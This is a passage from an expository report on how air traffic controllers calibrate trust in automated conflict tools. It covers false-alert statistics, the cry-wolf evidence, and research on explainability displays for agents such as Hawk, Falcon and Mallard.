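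Suppose a tool's proposals are right 98% of the time for level traffic and 70% for climbing traffic. If half its proposals concern each kind, it is right 84% of the time overall. A controller whose trust matches this average is perfectly calibrated to the tool as a whole. The table shows what happens over 100 proposals.

| Traffic | Proposals | Wrong proposals the controller expects | Proposals actually wrong |
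|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 50 | 8 | 1 |
| Climbing | 50 | 8 | 15 |
| All | 100 | 16 | 16 |

The controller distrusts the tool in level traffic and overtrusts it in climbing traffic, so the average describes neither.

This matters when the controller decides which proposals to check. Suppose a check takes 15 seconds and always reveals a bad proposal, and a bad proposal that slips through takes 60 seconds to fix. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of an error multiplied by 60 seconds is more than 15 seconds. The product is 1.2 seconds for level traffic and 18 seconds for climbing traffic, so the controller should check only the climbs. A controller who used the average error rate of 16% would get 9.6 seconds and check nothing.

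If a bad proposal takes 120 seconds to correct, the products are 2.4 seconds for level traffic, 36 for climbing traffic and 19.2 on average. A controller who trusts the average then checks everything and wastes 15 seconds on each level aircraft. Trusting the average can therefore lead to too few checks or too many, depending on how long a bad proposal takes to correct.

Real errors can do more than waste time, and no amount of time saved makes up for a loss of separation. Procter and Rouncefield report that British controllers learn in training never to rely solely on a tool when making a decision. The calculation is still useful for deciding what to check most carefully when there isn't time to check everything thoroughly.

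A controller could know that the tool is better with level traffic and still have what Lee and See call trust with poor resolution. A controller who put its reliability at 86% for level aircraft and 82% for climbing ones would have the order right but still expect seven wrong proposals among the level aircraft and nine among the climbing ones.

The average also changes with the traffic. In London Middle Sector, which Henderson and colleagues studied, most aircraft are climbing or descending. If 80% of the tool's proposals there were for these aircraft, and it handled descents no better than climbs, it would be right about 76% of the time. In a sector where 90% of its proposals were for cruising aircraft, the same tool would be right about 95% of the time. A controller who moved between the two sectors could think the tool had broken.

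Even with perfect calibration and resolution, a controller's trust does not show which proposals are bad. The controller knows that 15 of the 50 climbing proposals are probably wrong, but still has to find out which ones.

### Relying too much and too little

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called the two ways trust goes wrong misuse and disuse. Misuse is unwarranted reliance on automation, and disuse is the rejection of automation that would have helped.

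Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of misuse. Its automatic navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

Over-reliance may go unnoticed for a long time. A controller who stops checking level proposals from the tool in the example will usually be right, and each good result makes the next check seem less necessary. Under-reliance constantly wastes a little time because the controller repeats work that the tool has already done well, and this lost time never appears in an incident report. It can also be dangerous if the controller dismisses a correct warning.

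People can miss a machine's failure without being complacent. If a machine fails once in 10,000 decisions, someone who checks it only occasionally may judge its reliability accurately and will still probably miss the failure. Telling that person to trust the machine less would be misleading, because their trust was about right. The provider would need to add a second safeguard or make the failure easier to see.

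Attempts to increase trust can also backfire. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (2003), from EATMP, a European air traffic programme run by EUROCONTROL, aims at "facilitating and fostering human trust" in computer tools. This is a good aim when controllers underrate a tool. In the example, greater trust would help with level traffic but do harm with climbing traffic.

### Why most alerts can be false

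Conflicts are rare among the pairs of aircraft that software compares, so false alerts are hard to avoid. Suppose that 1 pair in 1,000 is in conflict, and that the software detects 95% of conflicts and raises a false alarm for 1% of the other pairs. Out of 100,000 pairs, it would detect 95 of the 100 conflicts and raise 999 false alarms.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 95 | 5 | 100 |
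| No conflict | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts are real, or about 9%. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. If p is the proportion of pairs in conflict, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, it is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Better detection would hardly change the result. Even if the software caught every conflict, only 9.1% of its alerts would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise the share to 49%. The share would also rise to 49% if the unchanged software were used in airspace where 1 pair of aircraft in 100 was in conflict. Controllers in two sectors could therefore form opposite opinions of the same program that are each correct for their own sector.

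The software in the table is correct for 99.0% of pairs, but a program that never raised an alert would be correct for 99.9%. Percent correct is therefore a poor measure of how useful an alerting system is, because most of the pairs it counts are ones that no controller would have worried about.

Rein and colleagues tried to establish whether Conflict Probe was accurate enough for the FAA to put on the main radar display. They first combined 34 comparisons from 12 experiments on imperfect aids. The aids tended to improve people's performance if the aids were right more than 65% of the time, although the uncertainty range for that threshold was 39% to 72%. An earlier analysis had put the threshold at 70%.

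They then applied this test to the probe, using engineering trials that had counted any two aircraft passing within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other. The result depended on which cases without an alert they counted as successes. The probe's score was above the whole range of uncertainty when they counted all the harmless pairs it had correctly left alone, and below the whole range when they counted none of them.

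The evidence for the 65% threshold is weak. Only two of the 12 experiments found any harm from an aid, and both came from one research group using similar tasks. Most of the participants were students. The analysis also found no reliable relation between the share of alerts that were real and how much people benefited, but that share was never below 23% in the experiments, so they provide little evidence about work in which only 9% of alerts are real.

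A low share of real alerts can be acceptable. When 9% of alerts are real, a controller checks about 11 alerts for each real conflict. At five seconds per check, that takes just under a minute. The checks are worthwhile if the controller had overlooked the conflict, but waste time if they were already dealing with it.

### Aids that work and aids that fail

Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman, whose 2001 experiment compared controlling with monitoring, ran two further experiments to examine whether a good aid makes controllers worse at noticing its mistakes. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), they gave fully qualified, experienced controllers a tool that pointed out conflicts in simulated Free Flight traffic. The tool was reliable in the first experiment and inaccurate in the second.

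The reliable tool improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. With the inaccurate tool, controllers were worse at detecting one particular conflict than when they worked without a tool.

Comparing the same conflict with and without the tool is a strength of the design, because people miss some conflicts anyway and a missed conflict alone would not show that the tool had done harm. But a result that depends on one conflict may partly reflect its geometry or timing, and it does not give a general rate at which controllers miss things. The participants were real controllers, so inexperience cannot explain the result.

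Not every experiment has found such a loss. In a 1989 study, summarised in the FAA's *Office of Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports*, people monitored simulated traffic with a conflict-detection aid that occasionally failed. The researchers expected that, compared with people who had no aid, they would be less alert and would detect fewer of the problems the aid missed. The results did not support this. One possible reason is that people who only have to monitor can spare the attention to check an aid, unlike controllers with other work to do.

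The kind of error may matter too. Rein and colleagues include an experiment by Ericka Rovira and Raja Parasuraman with certified controllers. An aid that missed a third of conflicts but never raised a false alarm brought almost no benefit. One that caught every conflict but was wrong in a quarter of its alerts brought a moderate, statistically significant benefit. This suggests that controllers cope better with false alarms than with misses, although the second aid was also right more often overall (75% of the time, compared with 67%).

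### Do false alerts make controllers ignore true ones?

Psychologists use the term "cry wolf" effect when people stop heeding an alarm after too many false ones. Air traffic control has plenty of false alarms to produce this effect.

The strongest warning comes from *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007). The FAA requested the study after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006. Controllers seemed to have either missed an alert or not responded to it properly. By then, the NTSB had found similar failures in 11 accident investigations since 2002.

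The researchers examined automation data and voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts from 5 en-route and 17 terminal facilities (terminal controllers handle traffic around airports). Controllers did not respond to 62% of the en-route alerts or 44% of the terminal ones. None of these cases led to an operational error. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they had acted before the alert 67% of the time.

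Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81 to 87% of conflict alerts were a nuisance, a range the NTSB later quoted in its report on the Washington collision. The estimate seems to combine alerts that received no response with those that came after the controller had already acted. For en-route centres, 62% plus two thirds of the remaining 38% is about 87%, and the same calculation for terminal facilities gives nearly 82%. The same team's later paper, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), gave lower figures of 62% for en-route centres and 44% for terminal facilities. The difference matters because an alert can correctly identify a conflict but be useless if the controller is already resolving it.

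Allendoerfer and colleagues warned that so many nuisance alerts could desensitise controllers and lead them to respond poorly to genuine ones. They inferred this from the number of alerts and from research on other alarms, but did not measure whether controllers who received more nuisance alerts responded worse.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, tested that directly. They used radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities to record whether each alert was true, whether and how quickly an aircraft changed its trajectory, and whether separation was lost. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with a higher rate of false alerts did not respond to true alerts less often or more slowly, and they did not lose separation more often. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the cry-wolf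 effect, in which false alerts teach controllers to ignore true ones, appeared to be absent, and that controllers often acted before the alert.

The two teams agree that controllers often act before the alert. They report different rates of bad alerts largely because they define bad alerts differently. Allendoerfer and colleagues think frequent nuisance alerts could weaken controllers' response to genuine ones, but Wickens and colleagues found no sign of this where it should have appeared.

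Of the two findings, only the one by Wickens and colleagues compares responses across different rates of false alerts, so it is the better evidence on this point. But it rests on only about 260 true alerts, spread over five facilities that no doubt differed in other ways. Comparing facilities also would not reveal whether controllers everywhere had already learned to ignore alerts. Radar tracks show only changes of course or level, so they miss cases where a controller looked at the alert, judged it correctly and gave no instruction.

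A more serious difficulty is that if controllers usually find conflicts for themselves, they will respond well to true conflicts whether or not they pay attention to the alert. False alerts did not make controllers in the data worse at resolving conflicts, but the data cannot show what happens in the rare case where a controller has overlooked the conflict and the alert is the only warning. Based on the figures from Allendoerfer and colleagues, controllers responded only after the alert in about one en-route case in eight, and even then they may already have seen the conflict.

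The accident investigations do cover those rare cases, but investigators study only the alerts that controllers failed to act on, not the many others that may have helped someone avoid an accident. Eleven failures in four and a half years establish that controllers sometimes miss or neglect an alert, but not that earlier false alerts were the reason.

Metzger and Parasuraman's result is compatible with that of Wickens and colleagues because the two concern different risks. Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers had a tool to find conflicts for them and did worse when it was inaccurate. The controllers in Wickens and colleagues' radar data mostly found conflicts themselves and used the alert as a backup. Together, the results give reason to worry about future tools. As controllers leave more of the searching to software, they will act before the alert less often, and the habit that seems to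 have protected them from the cry-wolf effect will weaken.

Neither result appears to have been directly replicated with current tools in 2025 or 2026. A Cranfield University study of upper airspace in West Africa, *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), counted 315 short-term conflict alerts over 11 months, or roughly one a day, in a system with more than 11 kinds of alarm. It warns that frequent false alerts which sound the same as other alarms might lead controllers to disregard them.

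The most recent evidence from operations rooms comes from interviews. In *Trustworthy AI* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2025), one British controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool displayed were never conflicts, and that controllers had to become good at "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another said that a tool was right about 90% of the time and that experience had taught them when to be careful. Procter and Rouncefield call this learning a tool's trust contours. These remarks fit the idea that controllers sort alerts instead of ignoring them all. But interviews cannot measure how often controllers dismiss a true alert, because a controller may never learn that it was true.

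### Is trust the right word?

When a colleague in the next sector agrees to take BAW123 at level 340, the controller trusts the colleague to do so. If the colleague forgets, the controller can reasonably feel let down and ask for an explanation. A conflict tool makes no promises and has nothing to lose, so one might argue that controllers can only rely on a machine, and that talk of trust wrongly implies that it has intentions.

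Lee and See acknowledge that the idea of trust between people is hard to extend to machines. In their scheme, a machine's purpose takes the place of a person's goodwill, but that purpose belongs to the designers. Here the objection seems right. A controller who trusts a tool because it was built to keep aircraft apart is really trusting the people who built it and approved it for use.

Procter and Rouncefield distinguish trust between controllers, trust in institutions, and trust in technology. A controller who has little experience of working with a newly qualified colleague relies on trust in the training and validation that qualified them. Similarly, a controller using a new tool on the first day has no record to judge it by, and relies on the provider and the regulator to have tested it properly.

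The word "trust" covers people's reasons for following a tool, which "reliance" leaves out, although reliance is easier to observe and the word does not suggest that machines have intentions. Two controllers may each accept 95 of 100 proposals, one after checking them all and the other after checking none, but only the first is likely to catch the next bad proposal. A controller who follows a tool because the traffic leaves no choice will probably stop when the traffic eases, while one who trusts it will carry on.

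The concept of reliance also doesn't cover who bears the risk. Under Lee and See's definition, the person who trusts must be vulnerable, as a controller is when following bad advice may lead to an investigation or the loss of a licence. The passengers risk far more, but they have no say in whether the controller checks the proposal, and most will never know a machine made it.

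## What a controller needs to ask of a machine's proposal

A controller who is unsure about a proposal can check it against the traffic or try to find out why the machine made it. The reasons may be quicker to check than the traffic, and over many shifts the controller could also learn from them where the machine tends to go wrong. Researchers have suggested many ways to present these reasons, but they use the same few terms to mean different things.

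### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, call a tool transparent if it reveals its inner workings and explainable if users can understand why it produced a result. (ATCOs are air traffic control officers, or licensed controllers.) A tool can be one without the other. A neural network that displays all its calculations is transparent, but a controller could not understand its result from them. A message that two flight paths will converge at 30,000 feet in five minutes is easy to understand but doesn't reveal how the software works.

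In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) instead treat transparency as the broader property and split it into explainability (how an agent makes a decision) and interpretability (why it makes that decision). The question "why did it do that?" therefore falls under interpretability in their paper but under explainability in the other.

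The rest of this discussion needs one meaning for each word:

- Transparency is how much of a tool's working people can see.
- Interpretability is how easily a person can follow that working directly, without a second program to translate it. A short list of rules is interpretable, and a large neural network is not.
- Explainability is the ability to answer a particular person's question about a particular result.

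The last of these is close to EASA's definition. As Fennedy and colleagues quote it, the agency's March 2024 concept paper defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Under this definition, a clear answer does not count if it is false or arrives after the aircraft have passed.

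EASA also distinguishes operational explainability, for the people who use a system, from development explainability, for those who design or audit it. For example, a controller wants to know whether level 310 is safe for BAW123 now, while a developer wants to know why the software has stopped forty aircraft lower than necessary this month. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) lists a third kind for use after operations, in governance and maintenance.

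### Four questions about one proposal

Suppose a machine proposes stopping BAW123 at level 310 when the controller was considering turning AEU666 instead. The controller might want to know which aircraft the proposal is about, what happens next, whether the proposal is still safe if the pilot responds slowly, and what was wrong with the turn. The table lists a suggested display for each question. The reading times are rough guesses, because none of the studies discussed here measured them.

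| Question | Display that could answer it | Time to read |
|---|---|---|
| Which aircraft is this about? | Coloured rings around AEU666 and any other aircraft in BAW123's way | About 1 second |
| What happens next? | A line for the planned path, marked where BAW123 climbs again | 2 to 5 seconds |
| Is it safe if the pilot is slow? | The time until which the proposal remains safe | 1 or 2 seconds |
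| Why not my solution? | A list of rejected solutions with the reason for each, or a trial run of the controller's own | 5 to 15 seconds |

Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues (2026) built a tool around a similar list for AWARE, a European research project, and describe it in *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration*. The tool stores the answers to ten questions about each conflict, including whether the next sector has to agree and whether the controller will need to give another clearance later. On a modest desktop computer, it checked all 45 pairs among ten aircraft in under a second and took one or two seconds to find and test solutions for one conflict.

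To allow for delays, the tool simulates each solution three times, with the manoeuvre starting immediately, after 15 seconds and after 30 seconds. It labels a solution conflict-free only if all three simulations are free of conflicts. Suppose BAW123 is cleared to level 340 and is climbing through 304 at 2,000 feet a minute. It will be at 309 after 15 seconds and at 314 after 30 seconds. An instruction to stop at 310 could work after the shorter delay but not after the longer one, so the tool would not label it conflict-free.

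A proposal is good for 30 seconds, after which the tool calculates again and may propose something else. If the controller spends 15 seconds checking the proposal and 10 reading an explanation, 5 are left for the controller to speak the clearance and the pilot to act on it. Reading an explanation can therefore use up the time available to act on the proposal. Pérez-Castán and colleagues made the 30 seconds adjustable, but a longer period would rule out more solutions.

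An assurance that a solution is safe is also no more reliable than the predicted flight paths it is based on. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. It describes software that generates many possible flights for the same aircraft, because controllers do not usually know how heavy it is or how quickly its pilot will respond. The framework calls for separate evidence for each manoeuvre and aircraft type.

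The hardest of the four questions to answer is why the machine did not choose the controller's solution. One of the AWARE tests used Swiss traffic with entry times altered to create conflicts. One aircraft was cruising at level 370, and another was about to descend to the same level and pass 1.5 nautical miles away in two minutes. The tool tried eight manoeuvres, rejected six, and recorded which aircraft blocked each rejected one. A controller who would have climbed the cruising aircraft by 1,000 feet could have seen from that record that other traffic was already at the higher level.

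The tool does not cover headings or speed changes, which is a serious gap. A controller who would have turned the aircraft by ten degrees would have learned nothing from it. After trials at the Malmö control centre in November 2025, nine controllers from providers in several countries said that headings, direct routes and speed changes were their usual first choices. They consistently asked for a "what-if" function to try out a solution before issuing it. Many also wanted several options when traffic was light or moderate, though some would accept a single one when busy.

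The Malmö interviews suggest that a good explanation would not always help. One example was a proposal to let two aircraft cross 7 nautical miles apart where local practice is to leave more room. The controller can see why the system classed the crossing as safe, and may agree, but will still feel obliged to watch it closely, which adds work.

### When controllers want an explanation

Most research on explanations has started from what software can display. Fennedy and colleagues instead asked eight controllers whether they wanted explanations at all. In video sessions of two hours or more, each controller imagined a busy sector in which an AI system proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's level. The researchers then went through eleven goals the controller might have, in random order, and asked whether each one called for an explanation. The counts for nine of them were as follows:

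| The controller's goal or situation | Wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | 8 of 8 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Learning from the machine | 6 |
| Understanding why two similar conflicts got different proposals | 6 |
| Settling a disagreement with the machine | 4 |
| Improving the proposal | 4 |
| Weighing the effect on other sectors | 4 |
| Deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar system | 1, and 2 more on request |
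| Agreeing with the proposal | 0, and 1 on request |

Controllers also wanted explanations when they doubted that a proposal was safe or thought the system was unfairly favouring one aircraft over another.

Seven of the eight controllers needed no explanation when they agreed with the machine's proposal, because they already had their own reasons for the same solution. When they disagreed, some would reject the proposal and saw no point in spending time on the reasons behind it. Others thought the proposal might reflect something they had missed, and one said an explanation could completely change a decision. Five saw no use for an explanation from a system they did not yet trust, because they would doubt the explanation too.

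Saving time on agreed proposals makes sense, but the controller and the machine can agree on a clearance for different reasons. Suppose the machine proposes level 310 for BAW123 because of AEU666 at 320 and another aircraft at 330 further along the route. The controller has noticed only AEU666 and agrees. When AEU666 has passed, the controller clears BAW123 to 340, through the second aircraft's level. Rings around both aircraft would have prevented this misunderstanding and taken almost no time, so the simplest display is worth having even when the controller agrees.

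Several controllers wanted to decide when to see more explanation. One proposed a "Why?" button that would bring up a short text or highlight the relevant traffic on the radar. Others wanted the option to switch explanations off. One said that keywords would be enough and "perfect English isn't necessary". The controllers wanted more detail, with pictures of the traffic, when reviewing events afterwards.

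Eight people are too few for the exact counts to mean much, and only three were qualified in area control, which handles en-route traffic. They were also describing what they would want from an imaginary system, and experiments with working displays have had mixed results. The unanimous result for reports is less informative than it looks, because the researchers described that goal as needing to document an action "and its rationale", which almost implies that an explanation is needed. Controllers also ranked reporting and talking to supervisors as the least important of the eleven goals, although the differences in ranking were not statistically significant. Their preference for no explanation when they agree with the system is more convincing, because the researchers' wording did not prompt it and the controllers gave a clear reason.

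### How Hawk and Falcon choose a clearance

Whether a controller can find the answer to a question on a display depends partly on how the machine reached its proposal. Hawk and Falcon, the two Project Bluebird agents that instructors failed on safety, work in very different ways.

Carvell and colleagues built Hawk from rules drawn from expert interviews, instructors' comments on practice exercises, and training material. The rules form a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens routes and reduces the time aircraft spend below their cruising levels. Hawk chooses only the next clearance. If it stops BAW123's climb at 310, it has no plan yet for the later climb to 340, which it will order when its rules allow.

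Falcon plans each aircraft's whole path through the sector as a series of points, each with two map coordinates and a level. Five aircraft with four points each already require 60 numbers. An evolutionary algorithm searches for good values by repeatedly generating a batch of varied plans, scoring them for safety and efficiency, and using the best to guide the next batch.

When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon finds the most efficient plan for it and identifies the other aircraft that this plan would affect. It then adds the aircraft that those would affect and optimises the plans of the whole group together. Suppose AEU666 is in BAW123's way but cannot descend because of a third aircraft below it. Falcon may solve the problem by turning the third aircraft, even though it is nowhere near BAW123. A controller looking at that aircraft alone would see no reason for the turn.

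Falcon's plan stops BAW123 because the plan as a whole scored better than the others it tried. No single step chooses the stop because of AEU666. This explanation is accurate but gives the controller nothing to check. Carvell and colleagues also found Falcon's solutions further from the techniques that trainees learn, because it is more likely to produce highly optimised paths than orderly, repeatable ones.

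### What controllers saw in the two agents

Procter and colleagues had controllers think aloud while watching both agents run a simulated sector. For a selected aircraft, the display ringed the relevant aircraft, those that limited its safe and efficient options. It also listed recent clearances and, for Falcon, drew the planned paths. The researchers chose these features after talking with controllers, who already look at traffic in terms of relevant aircraft and plans.

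The rings showed a fault in how Hawk assessed traffic. It had marked a flight called TomJet as relevant because a faster aircraft was behind it. The controllers pointed out that the faster aircraft was gaining at only 12 knots and concluded that TomJet "was never really relevant traffic". At that rate, it would gain 4 nautical miles in a typical 20-minute crossing, so a 15-mile gap would still be 11 miles at the end. Someone who saw only Hawk's clearances might have noticed that it was too cautious, but not that it was overestimating the risk of one aircraft catching another.

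The display was less helpful with flight AKK8. Hawk kept the flight on a heading when the controllers thought it could return to its own route, and they could not work out why. The display listed the clearances Hawk had given, which did not explain why it had held one back. Hawk has no plan beyond the next clearance, so the display also could not show when AKK8 would turn back.

Falcon displayed complete plans, and the controllers saw the benefit. But they also had to take in its plans for all the other flights, and one said "it is a lot to interpret". They found Hawk easier to follow, which may be because its decisions are simpler, because its display contained less, or both. The study could not separate these causes because the two agents differed in both ways.

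Understanding the agents did not always make the controllers trust them. One controller described becoming more negative each time an agent failed to act early on a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may distrust even a transparent and safe agent if it does not meet their own standards of good controlling. This distrust does not mean that transparency has failed, because a display that reveals poor planning should lower trust in the planner. If a provider judged displays by how much trust they produced, it would favour the ones that best hid the planner's faults.

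These findings are preliminary. Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part, and did not compare the participants with controllers who watched the agents without the displays. The comments are good evidence of what such displays can reveal, but not of how often they reveal it.

### Mallard's record of its reasoning

Kent and colleagues designed Mallard, the agent that simulates each plan before acting, to sort conflicts into 36 classes according to whether the aircraft are level, climbing or descending, how their tracks meet, and which is faster. Each class has a ranked list of standard manoeuvres. When its simulation shows a conflict, Mallard traces it back to the planned action that caused it and replaces only that part of the plan. As it works, it records which manoeuvre each clearance belongs to and what condition will trigger it, such as the aircraft being more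 than 5 nautical miles apart laterally.

A controller could use this record to trace a clearance back to the conflict that prompted it. In the detailed display, controllers can move along a timeline to see where two plans would conflict and replay how Mallard resolved the conflict. Kent and colleagues intend this display for training and for reviewing events afterwards. For live work, they propose a much simpler display with the planned paths, the clearances ready to issue, and alerts with suggested solutions. They have built prototypes of both but have not yet tested them with controllers.

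A complete record of Mallard's search would be far too long to read during live control. Mallard can apply up to three manoeuvres in a row to clear the conflicts it finds, and if new conflicts keep appearing, it goes back and tries other manoeuvres. With five manoeuvres to choose from each time, it could test 155 plans (5 + 25 + 125) before stopping, although its rules against contradictory instructions eliminate some of them.

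The record should also be able to show why Mallard did not choose the controller's solution, which could be for any of three reasons:

- Mallard tried it, and the simulation found a conflict.
- Mallard never tried it, because a manoeuvre higher on the list had already worked.
- The solution is not on Mallard's list.

Only a failed simulation is evidence against the controller's idea. Mallard accepts the first complete safe plan it finds rather than searching for the best one, so a solution it never tried may be as good or better. A display that listed all three as "not selected" would mislead the controller.

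### Explaining an agent that learned by trial and error

Hawk and Mallard follow rules that can be shown to a controller. An agent trained by reinforcement learning uses a neural network, so researchers usually need a second calculation to estimate what influenced its choice. The case study *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* reports that Project Bluebird has also trained an agent of this kind.

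Mehmeti and colleagues tried one method on a simple problem. Their agent steers a single aircraft across a square of 40 by 40 nautical miles, avoiding a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step it can turn 5 degrees left, turn 5 degrees right or continue straight. A network estimates the total future reward for each option, known as its Q-value, and the agent takes the highest. The explanation is a saliency map, a bar chart of how much that highest value would change if each input changed slightly:

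saliency of input s = ∂Qmax / ∂s

On a sample flight, the position of the no-fly zone had the longest bars while the aircraft was passing it, and the distance to the target did near the end. We would expect this pattern from a sensible agent, but it may not show why the agent turned.

The map measures what affects the expected reward, which can differ from what affects the choice. The table gives invented Q-values before and after a small change to one of two inputs, A or B.

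| | Left | Straight | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50 | 48 | 40 | Left |
| After a change in A | 40 | 38 | 30 | Left |
| After a change in B | 49 | 50 | 40 | Straight |

Only the change in B alters what the agent does. But the map would make A look ten times as important, because the value of turning left falls by 10 when A changes and by 1 when B changes. Measuring the change in the gap between the top two options would be better, because that change is 0 for A and 3 for B. This measure would explain why the agent turned left instead of going straight, which is closer to what a controller would ask.

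The no-fly zone also seems to have stayed in the same place throughout training. If so, the network could not have learned the effect of moving it, and the bars for the zone's position may mean very little.

Hamm (2026), in *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control*, compared three kinds of explanation. The first used SHAP, a standard method for dividing a program's output among its inputs, to score how much each surrounding aircraft had influenced the agent. The second was a map of which action the agent would take in different situations. For the third, Hamm changed the agent itself so that explicit rules decide whether it should follow the route or avoid traffic. The displayed rule is then part of the cause of the agent's action, although it does not explain why the agent turned left rather than right to avoid traffic.

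In a study with 26 people from industry and research, the explanations improved understanding by 19 to 61%, depending on the task. Trust rose by 0.22 on a five-point scale.

### A real cause or a plausible story

An explanation can fit the traffic perfectly without describing what produced the machine's proposal. The risk is greatest when a separate program generates the explanation afterwards, as with saliency maps. Fennedy and colleagues suggest letting controllers question a system in conversation, which would probably involve a language model. Such a model could use the radar picture to write a convincing reason for stopping BAW123 without access to the calculation behind the proposal.

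A provider could limit this risk by allowing the language model only to put the program's record into words, and then checking its sentences against that record. Project Bluebird already applies a strict standard to a simpler task, turning written requests into simulated traffic. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* describes using GPT-5 for this task and requires the model to pass all the basic tests.

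Hawk's rules and Mallard's record are safer in this respect because they are part of how the agent decides. A true explanation may still describe a bad decision, though. The display correctly reported that Hawk had treated TomJet as relevant, but the controllers objected to the reason itself.

A controller can test whether a stated cause is real by changing it. If a tool proposes level 310 for BAW123 "because of AEU666", the controller could remove AEU666 in a what-if display. If BAW123 can now climb straight to 340, AEU666 mattered. If the proposal stays the same, the explanation may be false, or a second aircraft at 320 may be enough to block the climb by itself. In that second case, removing either aircraft alone changes nothing, and the controller has to remove both to find the cause.

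A controller can also test an explanation by using it to predict what the machine will do next. If Hawk stops aircraft because others are slowly catching them up, it should do the same with the next such pair. A controller who learns the stated reasons and is still regularly surprised has grounds to doubt them.

Neither test is practical with a conflict two minutes away. During live control, controllers usually have time only to check whether the proposal is safe. They could try both tests in training, and providers could run the removal test automatically on thousands of recorded conflicts before putting a tool into service.

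For a single clearance, that may be enough. If level 310 is free and BAW123 can stay there as long as necessary, the clearance is safe regardless of why the machine proposed it. Human colleagues do not always give complete reasons either. Controllers told Fennedy and colleagues that instructors explain the same scenario differently, and that experts struggle to describe what they do automatically.

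The real cause of a proposal matters more when the controller has to decide how far to trust the next one. A controller who believes that a tool accounts for slow climbs, when it has only happened to propose low levels so far, will trust it too much with slow-climbing aircraft.

It also matters after an incident. Two of the controllers who wanted help with reports liked the idea of AI writing them in a way that protected the controller. An investigator would need to know what the software calculated and what the controller saw at the time, and a well-written account produced afterwards could make both harder to find.

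## Do explanations and familiar solutions change what controllers do?

A machine's advice can be easier to accept when it comes with an explanation or matches what the controller would have done anyway. European research projects have tried both approaches in simulators since the early 2010s, using prototypes built for the experiments. Much of this work concerns strategic conformance, the match between a machine's solution and how the controller would have solved the same conflict.

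### Replaying controllers' own solutions

Controllers had resisted several earlier advisory tools, and researchers suspected that the tools solved conflicts in ways controllers found strange. This was hard to test, because nobody had a program that could reliably solve conflicts in a particular person's style. The MUFASA project used recordings of the controllers instead.

*Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) gave an early report of the experiment, and *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes it in full. Sixteen people from the Shannon centre in Ireland took part. Most were working en-route controllers, and their experience averaged 2.5 years. They guided aircraft through a square sector 50 nautical miles across, using only headings and speeds because every aircraft flew at the same level. When they selected an aircraft, a ring around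 it showed which headings would lead to a conflict. The simulator ran at four times normal speed.

In the first week, the controllers worked without advice. Each planned conflict came up four times, with the map rotated and the names changed to disguise the repetition. In the fourth week, the same controllers worked with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its proposals were their own earlier solutions. The other half came from colleagues who had solved the same conflict safely but differently, for example by turning the other aircraft. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each proposal, and they said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

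| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 s | 5.9 s |
| Response time when accepting | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Response time when rejecting | 6.0 s | 7.2 s |

The difference in acceptance was statistically significant, and controllers also agreed more with their own solutions when they rated the advice afterwards. Traffic affected acceptance almost as much as familiarity did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of proposals in the busier scenarios and 57.0% in the quieter ones. The Shannon controllers also rated the advice higher in busy traffic, unlike the participants in NASA's 2007 trial, so they may have accepted more of it because they welcomed the help, not only because they were short of time.

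In half the runs, a proposal took effect only if the controller accepted it, and in the other half it took effect unless the controller vetoed it. Westin combined the two halves in the analysis, so the results do not show whether controllers were more willing to let a proposal through than to approve it.

### Why controllers rejected themselves

The percentages in the thesis imply that controllers rejected 64 of their 256 replayed solutions. The project page, TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, gives 61, or 23.8%. By either count, controllers rejected about a quarter of their own solutions when they thought a machine had proposed them.

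The controllers may have changed their minds since the first week, but they would have had to do so often. If they accepted every replay that still matched the solution they preferred, and accepted the others 56.6% of the time, the rate for a colleague's solutions, then about 58% of the replays would have to be outdated for overall acceptance to be 75%.

In a 2015 follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined this and two other possible causes with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. Participants saw the same conflict four times, hidden among other scenarios. The two aircraft were on tracks that crossed at a right angle, which left several reasonable solutions.

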